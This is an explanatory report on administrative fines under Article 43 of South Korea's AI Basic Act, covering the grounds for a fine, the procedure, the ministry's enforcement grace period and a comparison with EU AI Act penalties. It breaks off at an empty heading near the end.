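# Article 43 of South Korea's AI Basic Act: administrative fines of up to 30 million won

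## What can a company be fined for under Article 43?

Article 43 of South Korea's AI Basic Act lets the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, fine companies up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) on three grounds. A company can be fined for failing to tell users beforehand that its product runs on certain kinds of AI, or for disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a breach. Foreign companies above a certain size can also be fined for not appointing someone in Korea to deal with the ministry. Most of the Act's other duties, including the duty to label AI-generated images and video, carry no fine of their own.

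The Act's full title is the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, and some translators call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676. It took effect on 22 January 2026, together with the Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree that sets thresholds and other details the Act leaves open. The Act contains more provisions that promote AI than regulate it. In its statement on the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed support for research, training data and data centres alongside new rules for riskier systems.

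Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, has followed the Act since its drafting and has worked on proposals to amend it. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) describes it as the first "horizontal" AI law (one set of rules for AI across all industries) to come fully into force anywhere. The Act is modeled on the EU AI Act but has lighter duties and sanctions.

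### Whom the Act binds, and for which AI

The duties fall on "AI business operators". An operator is either a developer, which builds AI and provides it to others, or a deployer, which offers products or services built on a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a Korean law firm's note on the content industry, gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on top of AI models, as an example of a deployer. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is a user, as is a film producer who puts AI-generated effects into a film. Users have no duties under the Act, so they cannot be fined under Article 43.

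The word "deployer" can mislead readers who know the EU law, where it covers a company that uses AI in its own business. Park illustrates the difference with hiring software. One firm develops the software, a second resells it, and a third uses it to screen job applicants. The developer and the reseller are operators under the Korean Act. The hiring company, on the ministry's reading, is a user. It therefore owes the applicants nothing under the Act's notice rules, and is itself the party that the vendors must notify. (The EU AI Act would put duties on the hiring company too.)

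According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, but exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security. Government bodies can also be operators when they develop or provide AI.

Two kinds of AI matter most for the fines. Generative AI produces text, sound, images, video or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of the data it learned from. High-impact AI is AI that may seriously affect human life, physical safety or basic rights, and that operators use in one of the areas listed in Article 2. A translation of that article, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, gives the list:

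- energy supply, drinking water, and nuclear materials and facilities
- health care systems and medical devices
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments with a large effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessment
- the main operation of transport vehicles, facilities and systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on eligibility for a service
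- student assessment from early childhood to secondary education
- further areas that a presidential decree may add

The ministry interprets this long list narrowly in its guideline. Hiring, for example, counts only if the process is fully automated. The ministry has said that few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 and above, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over. So for most companies today, the risk of a fine comes from generative AI.

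### What kind of penalty it is

An administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) is a money penalty for breaking an administrative duty. The ministry imposes it, and unlike a criminal fine, it does not require a conviction. Korean law also has the penalty surcharge (*gwajinggeum*), which regulators often set as a share of a company's turnover. For example, the legal publisher Chambers describes a penalty of this type in Korean telecommunications law of up to 3% of the relevant revenue for forcing app developers to use a store's own payment system, with a proposal to raise the maximum to 6%. Article 43 caps fines at 30 million won regardless of a company's size or revenue.

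Article 43 is easy to confuse with Article 42, which has the same maximum fine. Article 42 makes it a crime for people who carry out duties under the Act to leak secrets they learn in that work or use them for other purposes. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, according to the summary in *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Justice. A company that hides its use of AI from customers commits no offence under Article 42. The official English translation, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), titles Article 42 "Penalty provisions" and Article 43 "Administrative fines".

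### The three grounds

Under item 1 of Article 43(1), an operator can be fined for **failing to give the advance notice** required by Article 31(1). An operator that intends to provide a product or service using high-impact or generative AI must tell users beforehand that it runs on such AI. The duty is broad but easy to meet. The operator can put the notice in the terms of service, the contract or the manual, display it on screen or, for a service on physical premises, post a sign. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), no notice is necessary where the use of AI is already obvious, for instance from the product's name, or where the operator uses the AI only for its own internal business.

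The notice goes to users, meaning those who receive the product or service. The Act has a separate term, "affected person", for someone whose life, safety or basic rights the AI seriously affects, but Article 31(1) does not mention affected persons. In Park's hiring example, a vendor that informs the hiring company has met its duty, even if no applicant learns that software made the decision. Park considers this a basic flaw. He argues that risk rules of this sort should protect everyone a system may harm, as environmental law does, and that business customers can protect themselves by contract.

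**No domestic representative.** Item 2 concerns Article 36(1), which applies to operators without an address or place of business in Korea. Such an operator must appoint a representative there, in writing, and report the appointment to the ministry if it meets any one of four conditions in the Enforcement Decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
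- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier administrative fine for disobeying a stop or corrective order

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Any one condition is enough, and the second is fairly easy to meet. A mid-sized foreign AI company can meet it without being widely known. The first counts all revenue, so a large foreign manufacturer with one small AI service for Korean customers would also meet it.

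The fourth condition depends on conduct rather than size. A small foreign company fined for ignoring an order must then appoint a representative, or it becomes liable to a second fine under item 2. Park paraphrases the condition as any history of fines under the Act, while Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration both limit it to fines for disobeying an order. The narrower version seems safer to rely on, since both of those sources specify which fines count. The condition in the final decree differs from the one in the draft that the Ministry of Science and ICT opened for comment between 12 November and 22 December 2025, so summaries based on that draft are unreliable on this point.

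The representative's job is to submit to the ministry the safety results required of operators of very large AI systems, to ask it whether a system counts as high-impact, and to support the operator's safety measures for high-impact AI. If the representative breaks the rules on these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the operator's own.

**Disobeying an order.** Item 3 covers operators that fail to carry out an order under Article 40(3). The ministry may order an operator to stop or correct a breach after an investigation confirms that the operator breached certain duties. For most of the Act's duties, the ministry can fine an operator only if it disobeys such an order.

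### Breaches that draw an order first

Article 40 lists the duties that take this longer route. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, an online guide by the international law firm DLA Piper, identifies them as those in Articles 31(2), 31(3), 32(1), 32(2) and 34(1). The comparison below sets that list beside the three items of Article 43.

| Duty | Article | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|
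| Tell users beforehand that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI | 31(1) | Fine |
| Appoint a domestic representative | 36(1) | Fine |
| Label the output of generative AI | 31(2) | Order, then a fine if disobeyed |
| Clearly mark realistic fake sound, images or video | 31(3) | Order, then a fine if disobeyed |
| Manage the risks of very large AI systems and report the results | 32(1), 32(2) | Order, then a fine if disobeyed |
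| Take safety measures for high-impact AI | 34(1) | Order, then a fine if disobeyed |
| Check in advance whether an AI is high-impact | 33(1) | Neither |
| Try to assess the effect of high-impact AI on basic rights | 35(1) | Neither |

Labels apply to the output of an AI product, whereas advance notice concerns the product itself. For ordinary generative output, an operator may use a mark that people can perceive or one that only machines can read, such as a digital watermark, as long as it also tells the user at least once, in text or speech, that the output is AI-generated. Realistic fakes need a mark that users can clearly recognise. For a fake video, this normally means showing a logo or similar sign throughout the AI-generated part, with looser rules for artistic works. A notice in the interface can be enough while the output stays within the service, but if users can download or share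 a file, the file itself must carry the mark.

A company whose image generator produces unmarked pictures has broken Article 31(2), and the ministry's first sanction is an order to add the marks. If the company complies, it is not fined. If it also never told users that the product was generative AI, and this was not obvious, it has broken Article 31(1) too, and the ministry can fine it for that without a prior order. If a user strips the mark from a picture and posts it, nobody is liable under the Act. Shin & Kim note that a bill to amend a separate law, on information and communications networks, would require people who post such content to label it.

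Article 34(1) requires operators of high-impact AI to have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI's results as far as is technically feasible, measures to protect users, and human oversight. They must also keep for five years the documents that prove all this, and post the main points on their premises or website. The decree exempts some products, such as digital medical products and self-driving cars, from all or part of these duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector.

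*Very large systems.* Article 32 is the Act's rule for frontier AI. It applies only to systems that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have a broad and significant impact on life, safety or basic rights. When Park wrote, in the first half of 2026, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, and outside estimates put only a few American ones above it. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and send the ministry the results. Both paragraphs of Article 32 are on the Article 40 list and neither is in Article 43, so here too, even a developer that sends the ministry no results faces an order before a fine.

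The duties in the last two rows of the table carry no sanction. An operator must check beforehand whether its AI is high-impact, but skipping the check is not a ground for an order or a fine. The risk is indirect, because an operator that wrongly assumes its system is not high-impact will probably also miss the advance notice and the safety measures, and those omissions do have consequences. For impact assessment, the duty is only to "endeavour", and the incentive is commercial, since public bodies must give priority to products that have been through one.

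The seriousness of a breach does not determine whether a company can be fined immediately. A chatbot company that leaves one sentence out of its terms of service may be fined immediately, while a company that provides fully automated loan screening with no human oversight gets a chance to fix the problem first.

### Two common errors

Press coverage often attaches the fine to the wrong duty. On the day the Act took effect, PYMNTS's *South Korea Breaks New Ground With Landmark AI Law* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that failing to label generative AI could bring a penalty of up to 30 million won. A company can be fined for a missing label only if it has ignored an order to add one. Failing to give advance notice does lead directly to a fine, and the mistake is understandable because "labelling generative AI" could loosely describe that notice. But the article treats clear labels on realistic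 content as a separate requirement and never mentions the order.

The US law firm Cooley lists "refusing government inspections" among the grounds for a fine, but Article 43 contains no such ground. Article 40 does allow the ministry to demand documents and send officials to a company's premises to examine its books. However, DLA Piper, the Future of Privacy Forum and Vietnam's Ministry of Justice all give the same three grounds for a fine, and refusing an inspection is not among them.

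### Amendments so far

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation records two amending laws since promulgation, Act No. 21065 of 1 October 2025 and Act No. 21311 of 20 January 2026. Neither appears to have changed the fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the Act as first promulgated lists the same grounds and ceiling as DLA Piper's account, which covers the January 2026 amendment and a July 2026 revision of the Enforcement Decree. The January amendment renamed and enlarged the national AI committee, defined training data, provided for AI research institutes and strengthened the position of vulnerable groups in impact assessments. The institute's translation shows no amendment from October 2026 or later, though an English edition can lag behind the Korean statute book.

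## How would a fine be imposed, and how large would it be?

The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to give advance notice or appoint a representative. For most other breaches, it can impose a fine only if the company disobeys an order. The company gets at least 10 days to respond before the fine and 60 days to object afterwards, and an objection takes the case to court. No single fine can exceed 30 million won, and a continuing breach normally leads to only one fine. The ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines until at least January 2027.

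### Investigation and order

The Ministry of Science and ICT starts a fact-finding investigation under Article 40 when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint about one. Article 31 of its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let it decline to investigate if it already had enough evidence or if the complaint was made for an improper purpose. The ministry gave no example of an improper purpose, but a complaint meant only to burden a competitor would be an obvious candidate.

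Even if the exception for evidence already in hand rules out an investigation, the case can probably continue. If anyone can download a video and see that it has no mark, officials would learn little more by visiting the company that made the tool. It would be odd if such clear evidence protected the company from an order, but it is unclear from the ministry's summary whether officials can issue one without an investigation.

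An order can follow once an investigation confirms the breach, and a company that obeys it pays nothing.

Some accounts leave out the two fines that need no order. Moon's *The Basic AI Act*, a lawyer's column for start-ups, mentions fines only for companies that fail to comply with the ministry's measures under Article 40. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's news summary, *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, likewise describes fines as following investigations and corrective orders. But Bae, Kim & Lee's law firm note, *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), includes both of the fines that need no order.

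Article 40's list does not cover notice or representatives. In those cases, the ministry can establish the facts under Korea's general law on administrative fines, which lets authorities investigate any conduct that can lead to such a fine and request data from public bodies.

### Notice, objection and court review

That general law is the Act on the Regulation of Violations of Public Order, in force since 22 June 2008. It overrides conflicting procedures in other statutes, so the AI Basic Act needs no appeal procedure of its own for fines. The Korean government's standards for drafting legislation, a manual for officials who write laws and decrees, summarise how it works:

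1. The ministry tells the company that it intends to fine it and allows at least 10 days for a response.
2. If the response does not change the ministry's mind, it imposes the fine. A company that pays voluntarily can get a reduction.
3. A company that disagrees can object within 60 days.
4. The ministry passes the objection to a court, which holds a separate proceeding on the fine. The ministry can take part if the court asks it to or gives permission.
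5. If the court upholds a fine, a prosecutor orders its enforcement and may delegate the collection to the ministry.

The ministry can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Before 2008, the courts did not generally require intent or negligence, although they excused people who had a good reason for failing in a duty. The current rule probably won't help a company that forgot to write a notice, since forgetting is fairly clearly negligent.

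A reasonable mistake about the law is a better defence. Suppose a company asks the ministry whether its system is high-impact AI, is told that it isn't, and therefore gives no notice. If the ministry later changes its view, the company has a strong argument against a fine. Under the draft Decree, the ministry normally has 30 days to answer such a question and can extend that once by another 30. (This doesn't help a company whose product uses generative AI, because the notice duty then applies whether or not the system is high-impact.)

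The ministry has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, so a year's delay in enforcement does not by itself prevent one. The right to collect a fine lapses five years after the fine becomes final. A company that doesn't pay faces late charges and possible limits on business that needs a government licence. For large or habitual debts, the authorities can also report the debtor to credit agencies, and the law allows detention for up to 30 days.

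### Setting the amount

Korean statutes usually fix only the maximum fine and leave the actual amounts to a schedule attached to a decree. This report omits the schedule's amounts for first and repeated breaches and its rules for reductions, because a search for the schedule in the final Enforcement Decree did not find it. The drafting standards show what such schedules normally contain, but the ministry may have departed from them.

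Under a 2019 guideline that the standards cite, a decree should set the fine for a first breach at no less than half the statutory maximum. If there is a special reason to go lower, the fine should preferably still be at least 30% of the maximum. For Article 43, these minimums would be 15 million won and 9 million won.

The standards also contain model wording for adjusting the amount in a particular case. The authority may cut the fine by up to half if:

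- the breach came from minor carelessness or a mistake
- the company tried to put it right
- the seriousness, motive or consequences of the breach otherwise justify a lower sum

A company that is behind on paying a fine cannot get this reduction. The authority may also raise the fine by up to half, for instance if consumers suffered serious harm or the breach lasted six months or more, but never above the statutory maximum of 30 million won. With a starting amount of 15 million won, the adjusted fine could be anywhere from 7.5 million to 22.5 million won. If the starting amount were above 20 million won, the maximum would prevent the full increase.

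Not every decree necessarily follows this model. Kang Mun-Soo (2009), in *A Study on the Reasonable Monetary Disciplinary Measures under the Korean Administrative Law*, examined 309 decrees and ministerial rules with standards for fines and found that 203 had no provision for reductions. That count is old, and Kang was arguing for such provisions, so they may well be more common now.

The maximum of 30 million won is high for a Korean administrative fine. The 2019 guideline recommends a maximum of 10 million won or less in principle, and preferably no more than 30 million where a higher one is necessary. The most common figure in the guideline is 5 million won for breaching a duty to notify and 10 million for disobeying an order. Kang found that only 29 of 538 statutes with administrative fines had a maximum of 30 million won or more. These comparisons exclude penalty surcharges, which can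 be far larger.

### Repeated and continuing breaches

Each breach generally carries a separate fine, so the 30 million won maximum applies to each breach rather than to a company's total fines. A company that gives no notice and also disobeys an order to label its output has committed two breaches, and the ministry could fine it up to 60 million won.

How to count breaches is less clear when one omission affects many people. If a chatbot's terms of service lack the required sentence, a million users may go uninformed. The most natural reading is that this is a single breach, because the company failed to do one thing. A company with several products that all lack a notice would have a weaker argument for a single breach, since the duty applies to each product or service.

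According to the drafting standards, an authority can impose only a first-breach fine while the same breach continues, even if the decree sets higher amounts for repeat offenders. The standards therefore recommend adding another kind of sanction or making the fine increase with the length of the breach. One such sanction in Korean law is the compulsion charge (*ihaenggangjegeum*), which an authority can impose more than once to pressure someone to comply with a duty. In 2009, Kang found this charge in 21 statutes, nine of which set its frequency at twice a year. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the AI Basic Act's articles shows no such charge.

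The ministry may be able to get around this where it can issue orders. If a company ignores an order and pays the fine, the ministry could issue a new order and treat ignoring that one as a new breach. This seems plausible, but the drafting standards do not address it, and a company could argue that both are the same breach.

Many decrees set higher fines for a second and third breach within a certain period. Of the 70 decrees and rules in Kang's study that did so, 63 had three steps and 49 counted breaches over one year. Under the current standards, the period is usually one or two years. Only a breach committed after the earlier fine counts as a repeat.

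Suppose the AI Decree uses a one-year period, and the ministry fines a company on 1 March 2028 because one of its products carries no notice. In January 2029, the ministry discovers a second product without a notice. If the company launched the second product in June 2028, the second-breach amount applies. If that product had been on sale since 2027, the first-breach amount applies again, because the company launched it before the first fine could serve as a warning. Even at the highest step, the fine could not exceed 30 million won.

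### Three invented cases

Suppose a Korean start-up runs a customer-service chatbot called "Minji from support". The chatbot uses generative AI, but the company doesn't disclose this in the chat window or the terms of service. Customers could easily take Minji for a person, and one of them complains.

The fine comes first here, because the company has broken the advance notice duty in Article 31(1). The ministry saves copies of the chat window and the terms, tells the company it intends to impose a fine, and waits at least 10 days. The company could argue that the use of AI was obvious, but the human name makes that hard. It would do better to add the notice at once, which doesn't cancel the breach but would let it ask for a reduction if the Decree follows the model wording.

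The maximum fine for this violation is 30 million won. However, the chatbot's answers are also generative output, so they need a label under Article 31(2). If the label is missing, the ministry must issue an order before it can impose a fine. If the company ignores the order, it risks a second fine of up to 30 million won.

Suppose a company sells a tool that makes realistic videos of people. The company states clearly on its website that the tool runs on generative AI, so it has given advance notice. But the videos users download aren't labelled as AI-generated. A woman finds a fake video of herself online and reports the tool to the ministry.

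In this case, the ministry investigates, confirms a breach of Article 31(3), and orders the company to mark its videos before imposing any fine. If the company complies, it pays no fine, even for the unmarked videos it has already released. If it refuses, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won after the usual notice and time to respond. The ministry cannot fine the person who made and posted the video, because that person is a user.

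A small foreign company with no office in Korea could face fines totaling 60 million won. If it is fined for disobeying the order, it must also appoint a representative, and it can be fined again if it doesn't.

**A large foreign provider with no representative** An AI company without a Korean office averaged 3 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year, well above the threshold of 1 million, but has not appointed a representative.

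The ministry can fine the company up to 30 million won without an order. If the company had carefully counted its Korean users and reached a figure below the threshold, it could argue that it was not negligent. Failing to report an appointment is also different from failing to make one, so the company could at least cite an unreported appointment when asking for a lower fine.

A company that pays the fine must still appoint someone. If it does not, the rule on continuing breaches suggests that the ministry cannot keep fining it for the same omission. The ministry might argue that the duty arises afresh each year, since the thresholds depend on the previous year's revenue and users, and that it can therefore impose a new fine of up to 30 million won every year. The general rules do not settle this. Collection could be difficult in either case, because late charges and limits on licensed business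 put little pressure on a company with no assets or licences in Korea.

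## Why has the ministry put off fines, and until when?

The ministry is unlikely to fine anyone before 22 January 2027. To give companies time to prepare, it began a grace period of at least one year when the Act took effect in January 2026. The Act's duties already apply, but the ministry generally neither investigates nor fines during this period. It has not set an end date, and some of the detailed guidance companies are waiting for may not arrive until after the first year.

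### How the pause took shape

On 8 September 2025, the ministry presented drafts of the Act's detailed rules to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, the ministry planned to respond to breaches at first with corrective orders and informal guidance instead of fines. It had not yet decided how long this would last.

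At a parliamentary audit on 29 October, Hwang Jeonga of the Democratic Party asked for ventures and start-ups to be exempt from both investigations and fines for about three years. Hwang cited an analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, to argue that Korea's rules could hurt its competitiveness. According to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*, the minister replied that start-ups felt real pressure from the prospect of investigations, and that the ministry was considering a pause in those as well as more than a year without fines. The worry about investigations makes sense, because having officials demand documents and examine its books could easily cost a small company more than the fine.

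Hwang also proposed giving companies time to correct a breach before the ministry fines them. This would have mattered mainly for the duties to give advance notice and appoint a domestic representative, because the ministry can fine breaches of those without first issuing an order.

On 12 November, when it opened the draft Enforcement Decree for comment, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised at least a year without fines. It was still collecting opinions on how long this period should last and how it should work, and its notice did not mention a pause in investigations. The official statement of 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, paused both investigations and fines for at least one year, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The announcement did not include Hwang's three years for start-ups.

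### What has stopped and what has not

A company can still break the law during the grace period, even though the ministry has put off fines. If the company behind the "Minji" chatbot was already selling it on 22 January 2026 without telling users that it runs on AI, it has been breaking the law since that day.

The ministry has also kept an exception. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported that it would still investigate cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. The International Trade Administration applies the same exception to fines. If a company's product contributed to a death in 2026, Digital Today's version would let the ministry investigate and issue an order, but it would hold back the fine. The International Trade Administration's version seems more likely to be right, since an order would be of little use after a death if the company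 could ignore it without being fined.

Neither account explains how serious a human rights violation has to be. A fake sexual video can do terrible harm to the person it shows, but the ministry's examples are meant to illustrate serious *social* problems, and harm to one person may not qualify. The woman who finds an unmarked fake video of herself therefore can't be sure the ministry would act on her complaint before the grace period ends.

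Corrective orders are probably rarer than the September plan implied. The plan relied on orders instead of fines, but an order normally follows an investigation, and the ministry is holding off on investigations. In most cases that leaves only informal guidance, and Article 43 contains no fine for ignoring it.

The grace period appears to rest on ministry policy rather than on the Act or the Decree. The ministry's November notice cites the main provisions of the draft Decree by article number, and none of them creates a grace period. The notice describes the grace period separately, as something the ministry "plans to operate". When the Act took effect, Digital Today likewise reported that the Act allows fines but the government had decided to defer them.

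If that is right, the ministry can extend or end the pause without asking the National Assembly, and companies have no statutory immunity for breaches during it. Given the five-year limit on fines, the ministry could in principle fine a company in 2027 for a breach that began and ended in 2026. This would be harsh, and the company could argue in court that it had relied on the ministry's announcement. A company still in breach when the pause ends would have a much weaker argument and is more likely to be fined.

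### When the pause could end

The ministry has put off fines for at least one year from 22 January 2026, so the earliest end date under the announced policy is 22 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have announced an end or an extension. In late October, *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026), an article in the newspaper Busan Ilbo, still gave the length as at least one year.

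It is unclear whether the ministry has used its exception. The Busan Ilbo article mentions no investigation or fine since January, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the article was about a list of requests from business.

Given the government's general direction, a sudden turn to strict enforcement seems unlikely. On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for future AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, ZDNet Korea). For rules on companies, the committee prefers to clarify existing standards before adding new duties. It wants fast legislation only where misuse of AI poses a real danger to life, safety or basic rights and existing law can't address it. These principles apply to bills rather than enforcement, so they don't settle when fines begin, but extending the delay would be consistent with both the principles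 and the unfinished state of the rules.

### The help desk and the unfinished rules

In the meantime, the ministry runs a help desk through the Korea Software Industry Association. The desk's experts, who helped draft the detailed rules, keep consultations confidential and also offer anonymous advice, so a company can ask whether it is breaking the law without reporting itself. The ministry's November notice also promised to help pay for verification, certification and impact assessments.

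The desk had received 461 online requests for advice by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 were about the transparency duties in Article 31 (advance notice and labelling), and 117 were about whether a system counts as high-impact AI. Together, these two topics made up about 71% of the requests.

One problem is invisible watermarks, which critics told 조 are hardly worth using because they require a separate message. One legal expert would put the labelling duty on the developers of AI models, who are technically able to add such marks, rather than on the companies that build services on top of those models.

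Parliament may change these rules. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would require developers to add machine-readable marks and service companies to add visible ones. Another would exempt simple editing such as colour correction. None of the bills 안 describes would alter the grace period, but a company could spend 2026 preparing for a labelling rule that parliament then replaces.

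The ministry has begun to revise its guidelines on which AI systems count as high-impact and what their operators must do, but fines may begin before it finishes. 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports a target of January 2027, with publication by the end of June at the latest. If fines begin on 22 January and the revision takes until June, companies could be fined under the old guidelines for about five months.

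This gap probably doesn't matter much for the safety measures that high-impact AI requires, since an order comes before any fine. It matters more for advance notice. Suppose a company sells loan-scoring software that isn't generative AI, so it owes its customers a notice only if the software is high-impact. If the company wrongly concludes from the old guidelines that the software isn't high-impact and gives no notice, the ministry can fine it without an order. The company could plead that it made a reasonable mistake, but putting the notice in the contract from the start would be simpler and cost almost nothing.

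It may even be unsafe to assume that such software isn't generative. The Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby group for large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests for changes in October. According to 박, the federation pointed out in one of them that the Act's definition of generative AI, read literally, could include systems that only predict a score or recommend a product. It wants the definition limited to AI whose purpose is to create text, pictures, video and the like. Until the ministry or parliament settles this, a cautious company would give notice for prediction systems too.

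It is just as unclear which systems count as high-impact AI. At a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, asked whether loan assessment, which is on the Act's list, also covers calculating insurance premiums or automated investing, and how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring. In January, the ministry's position was that a system is not high-impact if a human takes part in the final decision. Kang doubts that this makes the question easy, because if an employee decides on a loan after seeing an AI's score, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the result.

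Kang Ji-won's other example concerns who the law covers. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants could say that it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore not an AI business operator. On that reading, it would not have to tell applicants about the AI, and they might never learn that they had something to challenge. According to 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang Ji-won did not endorse this reading and wants the law to rule it out. The Federation of Korean Industries also wants clarity about in-house AI, but it asks for such AI to be separated from commercial services when it isn't high-impact.

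By 29 October 2026, the ministry had also not finalised two notices with the practical details. It published the draft on the duties of high-impact operators in March and the draft on the safety of very large systems in July. A company would at least learn from an order what to fix before any fine, but it might not have enough time to set up a proper risk management system.

Revised guidelines will not remove all the uncertainty either. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant impact" is, and that the criteria belong in the Act or a binding decree. A court hearing an objection to a fine could read the Act differently from the ministry.

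### The dispute over the delay

The ministry says it is delaying fines because companies need time to prepare and immediate enforcement would cause confusion. The timeline supports this. Companies had a full year between the Act's promulgation and its start, but the ministry opened the draft Decree for comment only in November 2025 and published the transparency guideline one day before the duties began, so few companies could have been ready. In a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support organisation, 98% of AI start-ups said they had no practical system for responding to the Act.

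That survey figure comes from Financial News' *[Editorial] As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), which nevertheless calls the grace period inadequate. According to the editorial, companies complain that being branded a lawbreaker destroys trust in them and makes it hard to stay in business, whether or not they pay a fine. It also cites the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which makes company heads criminally liable for fatal workplace accidents. The government promised guidance and time to prepare for that law too, but companies still had to spend heavily on legal advice and safety systems.

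The ministry has mostly suspended investigations as well as fines, so official findings that a company broke the law should be rare, which weakens the point about reputation. A journalist or a competitor can still accuse a company of breaking the law, and may well be right, but no grace period could prevent that while the duty exists. The complaint about cost seems better founded, because companies must comply now and pay for advice on rules that are still changing.

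Civil society groups, by contrast, object to the delay. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025), a report from the business daily Hankyung, lists it among three main criticisms of the draft Decree. The other two are that the definition of high-impact AI is too narrow and that hospitals, employers and banks that merely use AI have no obligations to the people it affects. Critics called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent".

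The end of the grace period will change little for many of the people these groups worry about. Lee cites Hyundai Steel, which sent robotic patrol dogs into its Dangjin plant in August 2025 and drew criticism for monitoring its workers. The system probably isn't high-impact AI under the ministry's criteria, so the company wouldn't have to meet the duties for high-impact AI in 2027 either.

The delay does matter for people whom the Act already protects, such as chatbot users who don't know they are talking to a machine, or viewers of unmarked fake videos. The ministry's argument about preparation time is weak here, because telling users in advance can take a single sentence, and the guideline on how to do it has been available since January 2026. Operators of high-impact AI have a much stronger case for more time, because the notice on their duties isn't final. The ministry could begin with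 fines for failing to tell users, but the pause it announced doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The pause covers only the ministry's own powers, so people harmed in the meantime can still sue for damages under ordinary law, though that may not be easy. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, said at the November seminar that the Act does too little about compensation and how developers and the companies running a service should share responsibility. When an AI system carries out many steps in a short time, it can be hard to tell which one went wrong. Jeong wants companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, but also wants the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before parliament adopts it.

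## Is the fine too lenient compared with the EU AI Act?

For large companies, Korea's maximum fine is far lower than the EU's. A company with a turnover of 1 trillion won that hides its use of AI from users risks a fine of up to 30 billion won in the EU, a thousand times the Korean maximum. At a turnover of 1 billion won the two maximums are the same, and below that the Korean one is higher. Whether 30 million won is too little also depends on what a company gains by breaking the rule. The fine may well be enough to make companies add a one-sentence notice, but it probably isn't enough where compliance is expensive or hiding the AI is profitable.

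### The EU's maximum fines

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three maximums, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the text with the amendments of 2026. Each combines a fixed sum with a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For a large company, the higher figure applies:

- €35 million or 7% for AI practices that the Act bans
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI
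- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. The 2026 amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category, except in cases involving banned practices.

A separate rule, *Article 101*, covers developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It allows the European Commission to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the rules intentionally or negligently. It sets no lower maximum for small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three times its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

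The closest EU match for Korea's fine for failing to give advance notice is the 3% maximum, because it covers the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU Act. Comparisons with Korea often use the wrong EU figure. For example, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a 2026 paper by Seungmin Helen Lee for the Stimson Center, a US think tank, compares Korea's 30 million won with the EU's €35 million. The EU reserves that sum for banned practices, and Korea's Act bans no use of AI outright, as FPF's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* points out.

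### What the EU can enforce now

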